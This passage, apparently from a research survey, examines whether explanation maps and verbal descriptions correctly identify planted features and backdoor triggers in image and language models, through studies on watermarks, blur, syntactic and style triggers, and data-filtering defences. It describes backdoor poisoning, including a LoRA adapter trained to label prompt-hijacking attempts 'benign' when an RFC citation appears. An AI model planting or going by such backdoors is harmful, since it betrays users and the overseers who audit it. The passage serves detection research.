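Zhou and colleagues first made sure that their models had to use the planted feature. In an earlier test by other researchers, each animal stood in front of a background that matched its class, and a correct map was supposed to highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on those pictures and found that it could also classify the animals without the background. Their remedy was label reassignment, in which they kept each picture's label with probability r, flipped it otherwise, and then planted the feature according to the new label. A model that ignores the planted feature can't have an expected accuracy above the larger of r and 1 − r. When r is 0.5, the original picture contains no information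 about the new label, so a model with 95% accuracy must be using the planted feature.

The answer key is the effective region, another name for the changed set. It is the union of the regions for all the planted features, because a model can also use a feature's absence. If positive pictures have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, a model may classify a picture as negative because the top is empty. If the key contained only the bottom watermark, a map that correctly highlighted the top would count as wrong.

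Zhou and colleagues explicitly require each change to be local. They note that a region covering the whole picture makes the attribution share 1, and that a method which selects features could pass by selecting all of them. Their five changes therefore leave part of each picture alone:

- blurring outside a central circle
- dimming inside a circle, most strongly in the middle
- a hue shift in a vertical stripe
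- randomly coloured pixels in a vertical stripe
- a watermark with the letters "IMG" and four random digits

They trained 100 networks to tell apart pairs of similar bird species, with r at 0.5, and applied one of the changes to the positive pictures only. About 70 of the networks were more than 95% accurate. For these networks, a correct map should have an attribution share near 1, whatever the size of the region.

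None of the five methods tested (plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average share of 69% when the region covered 40% of the picture. A random map would have scored 40%, so SHAP got a little less than halfway from chance to a perfect score. Its results depended strongly on the kind of change. The methods also often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. This is understandable for LIME, which can hide an existing watermark but can't add a missing one.

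The attribution share should also rise during training, as a network relies more on the planted feature. SHAP showed this most clearly with watermarks. For other methods and changes, the trend was weak or noisy. Making the change more visible didn't help consistently either, except for SHAP with watermarks.

In another 120 runs, Zhou and colleagues varied r between 0.5 and 1, so that the birds could also be informative. They used the Shapley value to divide a network's accuracy between the region and the rest of the picture. If r is 0.8, a perfect network has an accuracy of 0.5 by guessing, at most 0.8 from the birds alone, and 1 from the region alone. The region therefore adds 0.5 if it comes first and at least 0.2 if it comes second. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, which is at least 0.35, or 70% of the total gain of 0.5. In general, the region's share is at least 1.5 − r. SHAP's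 attribution to watermarks fell as r rose, as expected, but its attribution to the filter-like changes didn't show this trend.

### Whether the rest of the picture can matter

Requiring a share near 1 assumes that pixels outside the region can't contribute to the network's accuracy. This is plausible for a watermark but doubtful for dimming. The middle of a picture may be dark because someone dimmed it or because the bird is a crow. Comparing the middle with its surroundings, which are outside the region, helps to tell these cases apart.

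A made-up model with two inputs shows how much this can matter. The inputs are the brightness of a picture's centre, c, and the brightness of its surroundings, s. In ordinary pictures the two are equal, though they vary from picture to picture, and dimming lowers c by 0.2. The model computes s − c, which identifies every dimmed picture, while c alone does not. The gradient is −1 for c and 1 for s, so a gradient map that describes the model exactly still puts half of its attribution outside the effective region and gets a share of 0.5.

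Clark and colleagues call inputs like s suppressors. A suppressor is statistically unrelated to the label, but a good model uses it to remove irrelevant variation from an input that is related to the label. If Zhou and colleagues' networks used the surroundings in this way, some of the attribution that SHAP put outside the region was correctly placed, though their results don't show how much.

Like the uniform map, a map that scores perfectly on these pictures may not show which property is the trigger. If the hue shift and the coloured noise occupied the same stripe, the correct map would be the same for both.

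A location score can still separate good explanations from bad when the answer key is scattered, as long as the key is small. In a text experiment, Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels and changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. Articles made up 7.9% of the words. The classifier was over 97% accurate and used attention, a mechanism that weights the words before combining them. Some researchers treat these weights as an attribution map, but only 8.6% of the weight fell on articles, barely more than in a random map. By contrast, models that first select a few words and then classify the review from those words alone selected articles almost perfectly in all but one setting.

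### A blurred background

In Zhou and colleagues' test, the tester knows what she planted. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* whether explanations also help someone who doesn't know what was planted. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and in a single class they planted a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. They call all three features "spatially localized", although the background can take up much of a picture.

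To confirm that a network used the feature, they measured what was in effect the feature's attack success rate on pictures the network had put in other classes. They required a rate above 85% for a faulty model and below 10% for a normal one.

The measures compare maps using structural similarity (SSIM), a standard score for how alike two images look. Values of 0.2 to 0.4 count here as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The detection measure compares the faulty model's map of a picture containing the feature with a map that highlights only the feature. One false-alarm measure makes the same comparison for a normal model, which doesn't use the feature, so a high value is bad. A second false-alarm measure compares the two models' maps of the same picture. The cause-for-concern measure compares the two models' maps of pictures without the feature. If these maps look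 alike, someone who has no picture with the feature is unlikely to notice the fault.

The table shows how closely the maps matched the planted feature.

| Method | Hands: tag, faulty model | Hands: tag, normal model | Hands: blur, faulty model | Dogs: tag, faulty model | Dogs: tag, normal model | Dogs: blur, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
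| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.35 |

The faulty model's scores for the tag look good alone, but not when compared with the normal model's. On dogs, the gradient maps of the normal model, which ignored the tag, matched the tag better than those of the faulty model, which relied on it. A tester who had run only the faulty model would have concluded that all four methods worked.

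For blur, every score was weak, and guided backpropagation fell from best to worst on hands. The knee X-rays gave similarly low values, from 0.13 to 0.31. One appendix table contradicts the low hand scores, giving the hand maps a match of 0.49 to 0.92 for blur under a different name for what seems to be the same measure. The low figures are probably correct, because Adebayo and colleagues write that all the methods did poorly on blur.

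Blur was also hard to detect with explanations that don't point to a place. Concept activation vectors detected the tag and the stripes when the experimenters tested for them, but had difficulty with blur even then. A variant that finds its own concepts by first cutting pictures into segments isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples. It was ineffective for stripes and blur, since a blurred background isn't an ordinary segment. The third kind of explanation ranks training examples by their influence on an output. For all three planted features, the top of the ranking contained more examples with the feature when the model was faulty. But to see this, a user has to start from a test picture with the feature and know what to look for.

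Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Without an explanation, the median rating for a faulty model was 4. Among people who had not been warned about possible planted features, the median was 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation, so they became less confident but didn't reject the model. Among people who had been warned, the median was 2 with concept activation vectors but still 3 with SmoothGrad maps. A map may therefore contain the right region without leading its reader to the right conclusion.

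### Edges and brightness

A tag adds sharp edges to a picture, and blurring removes them. This difference in edges alone could explain much of the gap in scores, since Clark and colleagues found that maps highlighted a watermark whether or not it had been useful in training.

They tested how much the maps depend on visual prominence by reversing the colour encoding, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest. The pictures looked the same, and networks trained on the new numbers were about as accurate as before. Yet Gradient SHAP and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes an output's score back through the network layer by layer, gave the watermark less importance instead of more. Integrated Gradients did the same for networks trained on watermarked images. This is probably because these methods multiply by the pixel's value or its distance from a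 baseline of zero, and the bright watermark now had values near zero. Deconvolution, an older gradient-based method, and another version of relevance propagation still highlighted the watermark, which suggests that they respond more to edges.

Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animal pictures in the training data and lightened half of the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on these pictures relied heavily on lightness. Their score fell from 0.97 on similar pictures to 0.64 (chance is 0.5) when dark and light pictures were equally common in both classes. The correct answer for an explanation map was the lightness channel, which made up only a third of the input, so a map could be wrong by highlighting the rest.

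Four of the five methods gave more importance to lightness in brightened pictures and less in darkened ones, although both changes were equally informative. They did the same for networks that had never seen either change. The fifth, deconvolution, behaved roughly as it should. It gave lightness extra importance in both dark and light pictures, but only when the network had learned to use lightness. So a score can still rank methods when the trigger covers the whole picture, if the tester finds a description in which the key is small.

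The results come from one common type of network and the methods' default settings, so other combinations may do better. Clark and colleagues still warn that many benchmarks may overstate how well attribution methods work, because the planted objects stand out. They recommend planting features that blend into the picture. For a backdoor test, that would mean replacing the yellow square with a patch whose brightness and contrast match its surroundings.

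### Reading maps with a second classifier

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) dispute the pessimistic conclusion of Adebayo and colleagues, arguing that explanations contain much more information about planted features than people can see and that SSIM doesn't measure that information well.

They built artificial maps for a network that relies on a stripe. The ideal map highlighted the stripe and scored 1.000 on the detection measure, but a map of pure noise scored 0.965. This is surprising, because Adebayo and colleagues report a similarity close to zero for two random images. SSIM contains small constants that prevent division by zero. These can dominate the score if the differences between two images are small on the scale used, which may have happened here. A score of 0.8 may therefore mean quite different things in two studies.

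Cardozo and colleagues' alternative doesn't compare explanations with a known correct answer. For each planted feature, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They then trained a second classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to predict which kind an explanation came from. Its accuracy on explanations from the other 60 networks is the Explainer Divergence Score. A useless explanation method should score 0.5, and maps made of pure noise scored 0.512.

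One of the planted features was noise added to every pixel, so a location score based on the changed pixels would have been 1 for every map. On the new score, maps from Integrated Gradients got 0.717 for simple two-dimensional shapes and 0.987 for pictures of three-dimensional ones. When the planted feature was a small square in the corner, they got 0.799 and 1.00. The classifier could often recognise an affected network even from maps of pictures without any noise. On the three-dimensional shapes, it was right 98.4% of the time for such pictures from the unaffected classes, though their maps contained no obvious sign that a person could have used.

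This shows that Cardozo and colleagues are right about the information, but not that the maps are correct explanations. Training on noisy pictures may change a network's gradients everywhere, and the second classifier could detect that change without learning anything about why the network gave a particular output. For example, an attribution method that put a black dot in the corner of every map from an affected network would get a perfect score.

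The results also depend on which networks are compared. When Clark and colleagues compared networks that used the watermark with networks trained without it, the type of network explained between 3% and 26% of the variation in the watermark's importance, depending on the method. When both groups were trained with it, the figure was at most 3%. The watermark's importance was highest in the networks trained without it. A classifier that separates affected networks from clean ones may therefore be detecting unfamiliarity with the feature rather than reliance on it. A stricter version of Cardozo and colleagues' test would train the comparison group on noise in every class.

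### A shortcut that depends on word order

Even when a rule in text concerns structure, the set of tokens that an explanation should highlight can be small. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, inserted two made-up tokens, #0 and #1, into film reviews and online comments. The label was 0 if #0 came first and 1 if #1 came first. Neither token was informative alone, and they also put single tokens into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that a model couldn't rely on just one of them.

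The models had learned the rule. On texts with the pair, they were at least 99.7% accurate, compared with 50% for models trained on the original data. The key is the two tokens in the pair, and the main score is the share of those tokens that rank in a map's top two.

| Method | BERT, three datasets | LSTM, three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 1.00, 0.96, 1.00 | 0.51, 0.52, 0.56 |
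| Gradient times input | 0.31, 0.50, 0.47 | 0.92, 0.81, 0.88 |

The LSTM is an older type of network that reads text word by word. The two methods rank in opposite order on the two models, so a tester who tried only one model would recommend the wrong method for the other. A score near 0.5 often means that a map found one token and missed the other. On the online comments, a tester had to go an average of 13 places down the gradient's ranking of the LSTM's input to find both tokens. The LSTM probably used both, since the other method usually found them.

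These scores separate the methods well because the key has two tokens and the texts have 20 or more on average. But they measure only whether a map highlights the right tokens. A text with #0 before #1 has the opposite label from one with #1 before #0, yet a perfect map highlights the same two tokens in both. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that such maps don't show interactions between inputs. The researchers left out syntactic cues partly because a person would struggle to recognise even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted words.

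The syntactic template raises a further problem because nobody inserted a fixed pair of tokens. Suppose a map highlights only "When" and the comma in the sentence about the suffering child. The same map of the same model then gets a different IOU under each of three defensible keys. The IOU is 1 if the key is those two tokens. It is 0.5 if the key is every token that was absent from the original sentence, which adds "you" and "see". It is 0.29 if the key is the whole subordinate clause with its comma, which has seven tokens.

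### What a low score can mean

When a map gets a low score, the attribution method may be wrong, or the answer key, or both. A tester can often find out which by experimenting on the model. Suppose a map of a dimmed picture puts half of its attribution on the surroundings, where Zhou and colleagues' key puts none. The tester can brighten only the surroundings in an undimmed picture. If the model then treats the picture as dimmed, the surroundings belong in the key. If brightening them has no effect at any strength, the attribution there is probably a mistake.

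The LSTM results look like a fault of the method, because gradient times input found both tokens in the same models. The cause of the blur results is less clear. Adebayo and colleagues' key contains the whole background, but a network could recognise the blur from the border between the sharp dog and its surroundings. A map that matched the key would then be wrong. The tester could blur only a band along the border, or only the area beyond it, and see which makes the network predict the planted class.

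A method may still fail after the key is corrected. If the network turned out to use only the border, Adebayo and colleagues' maps might still miss it, or might highlight it merely because it has an edge. To rule out the second possibility, the tester has to score the same method against the corrected key on a network that ignores blur.

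## Whether models learn the intended trigger or a simpler cue

A model trained with a syntactic backdoor could learn any feature that separates the poisoned sentences from the clean ones, not only the intended template. The poisoned sentences also contain a comma, and most open with one of a few words, such as "when" or "if". Simpler features like these that accompany the intended trigger are surface cues. A tester who checks a map of the backdoor against the template assumes that the model learned the template and not a surface cue.

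Suppose a map of "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure" highlights only "When" and the comma. If the model responds to those two tokens, the map is right and the designer is wrong about what triggers the backdoor. If the model responds to the position of the clause, the map leaves out why it responds, and a correct explanation has to mention the structure of the sentence. How far the three views disagree about a template or a style therefore depends on which cue the model learned. If models nearly always learn just a few tokens, maps may explain these backdoors quite well.

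The two explanations also lead to different predictions. "Once you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure" fits the template but opens with a less usual word, so only a model that learned the template should give the planted output. "There is no pleasure, not even when a child laughs" has "when" and a comma but doesn't fit the template, so only a model that learned those two tokens should give the planted output.

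### Cues in the poisoned data

One can look for surface cues in the training data without training a model. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, score how strongly each word goes with each label:

z = (p̂(y|a) − p(y)) / √( p(y)·(1 − p(y)) / n )

Here a is a feature, such as the word "if", and n is the number of training sentences that contain it. p̂(y|a) is the share of those sentences labelled y, and p(y) is the share of the whole dataset labelled y. Suppose half of all sentences are labelled negative, and "if" occurs in 400 sentences, 360 of them negative. Then z is (0.9 − 0.5)/0.025 = 16. If "if" occurred in only 40 sentences, 36 of them negative, z would be about 5, because a lopsided share is more likely to arise by chance in a small sample.

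He and colleagues computed the same score for parse paths. A parse path is the route from the top of a sentence's parse tree down to the grammatical category of a single word, for example from a noun phrase through an adjective phrase to an adverb. They poisoned 20% of the training data in four datasets with the syntactic template from *Hidden Killer*. Then they discarded every training sentence containing a feature whose score was at least about 18 standard deviations from the average.

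| Dataset | Poisoned sentences missed, words | Poisoned sentences missed, parse paths | Clean sentences lost, words | Clean sentences lost, parse paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 1.2% | 0.5% | 26.5% | 25.0% |
| OLID (offensive tweets) | 1.2% | 3.9% | 1.1% | 24.1% |
| AG News (news topics) | 25.9% | 8.0% | 12.1% | 7.3% |
| QNLI (questions and answers) | 0.5% | 10.6% | 2.9% | 10.0% |

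Although the trigger was a sentence structure rather than particular words, a filter that uses only single words caught about 99% of the poisoned sentences on three of the four datasets. On the tweets and on QNLI, it caught more poisoned sentences and discarded fewer clean ones than the filter designed for syntax. Filtering by pairs of adjacent words was almost useless. After He and colleagues filtered SST-2 this way, the attack success rate was still 94.8%.

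This shows that the data contained a word cue, but not that the model used it. Even if a word marks nearly every poisoned sentence, the model may rely on the clause, which marks them too.

The defence results do not close this gap. On QNLI, a filter that removes whole sentences based on single words cut the attack success rate from 99.1% to 19.6%. We would expect this drop whether the model relied on those words or on the subordinate clauses, because the filter removes both.

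The AG News result is more informative. It shows that the model didn't need the most obvious word cues to learn the backdoor. He et al. filtered by parse paths and then by words, which removed about 93% of the poisoned sentences. A model trained on the remaining data still gave the planted output for 99.5% of the triggered test sentences. The surviving poisoned sentences had none of the words or paths on the filters' lists, so the model must have learned the backdoor from something else they shared with the test sentences, possibly the template or words whose scores were high but not extreme.

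He and colleagues didn't test a writing style, but styles also come with typical words. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025) gives "behold" as an example for Biblical style and the hash sign for tweets. It also lists traits of Biblical style that don't depend on any single word, including a formal tone, unusual word order and repetition. A model trained on Biblical rewrites could learn any of these cues or several together.

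In their own rewrites, a style can lose its most typical marker and still work as a trigger. A review that calls a film a "routine, harmless diversion" becomes, in tweet style, a complaint about another day and another distraction, with two hashtags at the end. A version that uses only one trait of that style, informal language with internet slang, calls the film "a chill, low-key distraction". The attack success rate was 88.2% for the full tweet style and 97.3% for the single trait. The attack therefore didn't require hashtags, though "chill" and "low-key" may have served as the cue instead.

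### Crossing a style with its marker words

To find out which cue a model uses, a tester has to separate the cues in the test sentences. The following test is constructed, and so are its numbers. The intended trigger is Biblical style, and the suspected surface cue is the word "behold". The tester writes four versions of each review:

- Neither: "The film was dull, but its ending was good."
- Marker only: "Behold, the film was dull, but its ending was good."
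- Style only: "The film was dull in the eyes of all the people, but its ending was good in their eyes."
- Both: "Behold, the film was dull in the eyes of all the people, but its ending was good in their eyes."

Suppose the model gives the planted output to 95% of texts that contain whatever it learned to respond to and to 5% of all others. The possible rules then predict these firing rates, meaning how often each version sets off the planted output:

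| Version | Responds to the style | Responds to the marker | Either is enough | Needs both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Marker only | 5% | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| Style only | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| Both | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The first and last rows are the same in every column. Researchers usually measure these two rows, because they compute clean accuracy on ordinary texts and attack success rate on texts that have the style and all the features that accompany it. The high success rates that Qi and colleagues report for Biblical style are therefore compatible with all four rules, which differ only in the two middle rows.

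A tester can summarise the table with three differences. The effect of the marker is the average of two gaps, "both" minus "style only" and "marker only" minus "neither". The effect of the style is the average of "both" minus "marker only" and "style only" minus "neither". The interaction is

both − style only − marker only + neither

The interaction is 0 if the model responds to one cue alone, 90 points if it needs both, and −90 points if either is enough. If the model needs both cues, a map that highlights "behold" is correct but incomplete, because someone who saw only that map would wrongly expect the word to set off the backdoor in an ordinary review.

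An easier version of the test uses the restyled test sentences the tester already has. She sorts them by whether they contain a marker, such as "behold", and compares how often the backdoor fires in each group. This comparison is weaker because sentences with "behold" are probably more Biblical in other respects too.

High attack success rates rule out some simple cues. Suppose "behold" occurred in 60% of the restyled sentences, and the model gave the target label to 95% of sentences with the word and 5% of those without it. The attack success rate would be 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 5% = 59%. A rate above 90% therefore excludes, as the only cue, any single word that is missing from many of the triggered texts. In the syntactic case it excludes "when", since many triggered sentences open with "if" or "because" instead. Nearly all of them contain a comma, but a model that responded to every comma would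 mislabel many clean sentences, which would noticeably lower its clean accuracy.

The remaining possibility for the syntactic trigger is a combined cue, such as one of several opening words followed later by a comma. This cue gets closer to the template as the list of opening words grows. If the list included every word that can introduce a subordinate clause at the start of a sentence, only unusual sentences would distinguish the cue from the template, and a tester might reasonably accept either as an explanation.

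### What can spoil the test

The style may produce the target label without any backdoor. Shen and colleagues found that a clean model gave the target label to about 80% of film reviews in a Biblical style. At that rate, a backdoored model that had learned only the word "behold" would still give the target label to roughly 80% of the "style only" texts, and a tester would wrongly conclude that it had learned the style. The tester should therefore run a clean model on the same four versions.

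The tester's list of markers may also be incomplete. If the model learned to respond to both "unto" and "behold", and she removed only "behold", many of her "style only" texts would still set off the backdoor. A tester who has the poisoned data can reduce this risk by using scores like those of He and colleagues to rank all words by their association with the target label, then removing the top fifty. She can then use the crossed test to find out which of those words the model uses.

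The rewriting tool can also leave traces other than style and marker words. In an example from He and colleagues, the paraphrasing model turned "it's a charming and often affecting journey" into "when he's charming, he's charming". The new sentence fits the template, but it is repetitive and has lost most of its content, so a model could learn to respond to clumsy repetition instead. To control for this, a tester can use the same tool to rewrite the "neither" and "marker only" texts into some other structure, so that all four versions carry its traces.

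### A phrase whose structure did almost nothing

The closest published match to the crossed test uses an inserted phrase instead of a style. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, to classify prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack a model with hidden instructions. The training changed only a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the model. The planted output was "benign", and the trigger was the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" at the start of the prompt. RFCs are numbered documents that set out internet standards.

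The phrase has a distinctive token, "RFC", and a set structure, a technical authority followed by a numbered section. Lelle expected the model to learn the structure because it seemed a more compact rule than an exact string. He tested this by putting 42 different phrases in front of hijacking attempts and recording how often the model classified the prompt as benign. Some phrases cited other RFCs, some cited other standards in the same form, and some had no section number.

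| Phrase | 15 poisoned examples | 25 poisoned examples | 50 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| New RFC, with section | 16% | 92% | 96% |
| RFC, no section | 11% | 81% | 90% |
| Other authority, with section | 8% | 20% | 17% |
| Other authority, no section | 6% | 16% | 18% |

With 50 poisoned examples, "RFC" has an effect of about 76 points and the section number has an effect of 2.5. The interaction is 7 points, so the backdoor barely depended on the two appearing together. Lelle concludes that the model learned the token and not the structure, although both appeared in every poisoned example.

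The word that mattered also differed between models. When Lelle planted the same phrase in a model of another family, Llama 3.2 1B, the model learned to respond to the first word. Phrases that began with a lower-case "per" set off the backdoor 90% of the time on average, and other phrases only 5% of the time. On the same prompt, a correct map should therefore highlight mainly "RFC" for the Qwen model and "per" for the Llama model. In both cases, a map that highlighted only the right word would have an IOU of 0.2 when marked against the whole five-word phrase.

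The amount of poisoned data mattered too. With 15 poisoned examples, the exact training phrase worked 25% of the time and new RFC citations 16% of the time. With 50, the figures were 100% and 96%. Lelle suggests that the model at first stays close to the memorised phrase and moves to the more general "RFC" cue as the evidence gets stronger. An explanation that is right for a model trained on a few poisoned examples could therefore be too narrow for one trained on more.

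A second trigger, a longer phrase of common words about an administrator's override, didn't reduce to one token. It still worked with a different verb or a different ending, but not with different capitalization, and none of the other kinds of phrase in the set worked. Lelle therefore doesn't claim that models always pick out a single token.

This result may not carry over to styles. Lelle's single-author preprint covers only one task, and the phrases within each group differ in more than the token and the section number. More importantly, "RFC" was in every poisoned example and would rarely occur elsewhere, so it was a nearly perfect cue, whereas "behold" is in only some Biblical sentences. A model trained on a style has to combine several imperfect cues or find something more general, and an experiment in which one token was enough can't show which it does.

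Planting one trigger can also create others that the designer never chose, as Ya and colleagues found for patches. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *Patronus* that language models such as RoBERTa and DeBERTa may acquire unexpected additional triggers when someone plants inserted words as triggers. So even when the planted trigger is an inserted word, the simplest kind of text trigger, naming that word may not fully explain what sets off the backdoor in these models.

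### Templates without an attacker

Models may connect sentence patterns with particular answers even if nobody plants a backdoor. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studies whether language models tie a syntactic template to a subject, such as geography or the arts. Its templates are sequences of parts of speech rather than the top levels of a parse tree. "Where is Paris located?" and the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" both have the pattern adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. In the paper's opening example, a model answers "France" to both.

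For a controlled test, they fine-tuned three sizes of the language model OLMo-2 on facts from Wikipedia. Each type of fact had its own template. For instance, a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country. They kept every template vague about the relation so that the wording wouldn't reveal the subject. Then they varied the wording and recorded how often the model answered correctly with the fact's own template and with one from another subject.

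| Wording | Own template: 1B, 7B, 13B | Other subject's template: 1B, 7B, 13B |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.93, 0.92, 0.94 | 0.42, 0.51, 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.91, 0.91, 0.93 | 0.40, 0.43, 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.90, 0.90, 0.93 | 0.41, 0.49, 0.56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 0.24, 0.22, 0.13 | 0.25, 0.27, 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 0.53, 0.75, 0.84 | 0.44, 0.63, 0.50 |

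Accuracy fell by 0.41 to 0.54 when the same fact came in another subject's training template, so the models had learned to connect something about the phrasing with the subject. It made almost no difference whether the words were synonyms or antonyms of the original ones. Shaib and colleagues take this as a sign that syntax can override meaning.

The row with random words makes it doubtful that the models relied on syntax alone. Those prompts keep the whole sequence of parts of speech, so a model that relied on the sequence should have done well on them, but accuracy was 0.24 at best. An antonym prompt such as "Where is Paris undefined?" changes one word and leaves "Where is Paris" intact. The models may therefore have relied on small words that the antonym prompts keep and the random prompts lack, either alone or together with a template.

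Under Shaib and colleagues' scheme, a model that ties words to a subject should do well with synonyms but badly with antonyms and random words. A model that ties syntax to a subject should do well with all three. The fine-tuned models did well with antonyms but badly with random words, so they fit neither pattern. A fully crossed test would also include prompts that keep the small words but break the template, such as the same words in a different order.

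Shaib and colleagues also tested models that others had trained. When judging the sentiment of tweets, OLMo-2-7B had an accuracy with synonyms of 0.85 on the task's own templates and 0.48 on the others. With random words, its accuracy was low on both, at 0.15 and 0.14, which is closer to their description of a word cue. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.36 with synonyms and stayed at 0.50 with random words. The researchers call their results on GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they can't confirm that these models saw the dataset the templates come from.

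The way the researchers sorted the templates weakens this part further. For each input, they counted a template as in-domain if the model had answered correctly with its original wording, and as cross-domain if it had answered wrongly. Synonyms change the wording only a little, so the model will tend to be right again on in-domain templates and wrong again on cross-domain ones. Some of the drop would appear even if the model did not associate templates with subjects. The fine-tuning experiment avoids this problem because the researchers assigned the templates themselves.

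If a model already associates a kind of sentence with a kind of answer, part of its response to a syntactic trigger may come from its ordinary training data rather than the poisoned examples.

### A sunset that turned out to be purple

Image styles also contain simple cues. *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used a style-transfer model to make ordinary photographs look like sunset scenes. A sunset look involves colour, the direction of the light, the glow near the horizon and the contrast between sky and land. In the paper's example, a classifier trained on the restyled pictures learned to respond to a purplish colour, and a filter that made ordinary photographs purplish was enough to set off the backdoor.

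Their explanation is that the restyled pictures shared many features and that the purplish colour was enough for high accuracy in training. Once the model had learned to use the colour, nothing pushed it to learn the rest of the style.

The example covers three of the crossed test's four cases, namely ordinary pictures, pictures with the full style, and pictures with the colour but not the style. It leaves out pictures with the rest of the sunset style but not the purple. If those also set off the backdoor, the colour would be one of two sufficient cues, and "because it is purplish" would be only part of the explanation. A tester could make such pictures by restoring the original colours of restyled photographs without changing the light and shade.

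If the model learned only the colour, the designer's label "sunset" is wrong, just as "subordinate clause" would be wrong for a model that responds to "when" and a comma. A map can highlight a word cue because it occupies a specific place in the sentence, but a purplish tint covers the whole picture, as the sunset did. Naming the tint makes the verbal explanation shorter and more accurate, but a map still has no small region to highlight.

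When the trigger is a purple tint over the whole picture, the model might learn to respond only to purple in the upper part, where the sky usually is. To check, a tester could tint only the top half of some pictures and only the bottom half of others. If only the top-half tint set off the backdoor, an explanation map that highlighted the top half would be correct, even though the designer described the trigger as a tint over the whole picture and the full tint changes pixels throughout it.

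### Topics, dates and cases absent from training

Semantic triggers need the same test, but it is harder to run. Suppose the trigger is the topic of beekeeping and the suspected cue is the word "bee". If an essay on hives that never uses the word sets off the backdoor and a report on a spelling bee doesn't, "bee" is not the cue. But the model may still be responding to other words, such as "hive", "honey" and "smoker". A writer can't remove all the words that go with a topic and still write about it, so the most a tester can show is that no short list of words accounts for the output.

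A trigger can also depend on time, for example on whether a text describes events later than the model's training data. The obvious surface cue is the year, which a tester could check by putting a late date on an old event or removing the date from a recent one. New names are harder to test. A headline about a recently elected president contains a name that was rare in the training data, and replacing it with an older name changes the event.

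Some backdoors may be inductive, meaning that the model generalises from the poisoned examples to a rule that also covers cases absent from training. For example, a model poisoned with texts about honeybees, wasps and ants might later give the planted output for a text about termites. The designer may have intended the rule "insects that live in colonies", or she may have thought only of the three insects she used.

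The termite text is a problem for each view of the right answer. Nobody altered the text, so it has no changed set. The designer's intention may not cover termites. Word scores for the poisoned data don't directly help either, because if "termite" never occurs there, n is 0 and z is undefined. The remaining option is to find out which property the termite text shares with the poisoned texts and check that the model responds to it.

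A backdoor that fires on a case the model couldn't have memorised may still depend on familiar words rather than meaning. In Lelle's experiment, the model called prompts benign 96% of the time when they cited RFCs that were not in the poisoned examples, but those citations all contained the familiar token. Similarly, the termite text may contain "queen", "colony" or "nest", as the texts on bees and ants did. The tester needs a passage on termites that avoids these words and an article on chess or colonial history that uses them. If only the termite passage sets off the backdoor, an explanation in terms of social insects is much better supported than it was by the first termite text alone.

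## Whether an answer in words can be marked right or wrong

A tester who concludes that a model responds to texts about social insects can't check that description against a mask, so someone has to judge whether it is right. Researchers have mostly let people pick the trigger from a list or compared a free answer with the designer's description. Both methods can be used for styles and concepts, but either way an answer counts as right if it agrees with the designer, who may be wrong about what the model learned.

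### Choosing the trigger from a list

The benchmark in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* has twelve triggers, including the fork, planted in one ImageNet classifier, a ResNet-50.

| Trigger | Kind | Works on | Planted output | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Patch | Any picture | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Clownfish | Patch | Any picture | Albatross | 93.3% |
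| Green star | Patch | Wallets | Orangutan | 98.0% |
| Strawberry | Patch | Red wolves | Goose | 92.0% |
| Jaguar | Style | Any picture | Vizsla (a dog) | 98.1% |
| Elephant skin | Style | Any picture | Ice cream | 100% |
| Jellybeans | Style | Piggy banks | Ruler | 96.0% |
| Wood grain | Style | Ladles | Capuchin | 82.0% |
| Fork | Object | Any picture | Cicada | 30.8% |
| Apple | Object | Any picture | Bucket | 38.7% |
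| Sandwich | Object | Any picture | Cellphone | 37.2% |
| Donut | Object | Any picture | Spoonbill | 42.8% |

The researchers stamped patches on one training picture in 3,000 and restyled pictures at the same rate. For the object triggers, they used a detector to find photographs that already contained the object, such as a fork, and changed only the labels, for about one picture in 1,500.

Four of the triggers work on only one class of picture. For example, the green star makes the model label wallets as orangutans. The researchers also put the star on pictures of other things without changing their labels, so that the model would learn to respond to it only on wallets. A complete explanation would therefore mention the wallet as well as the star.

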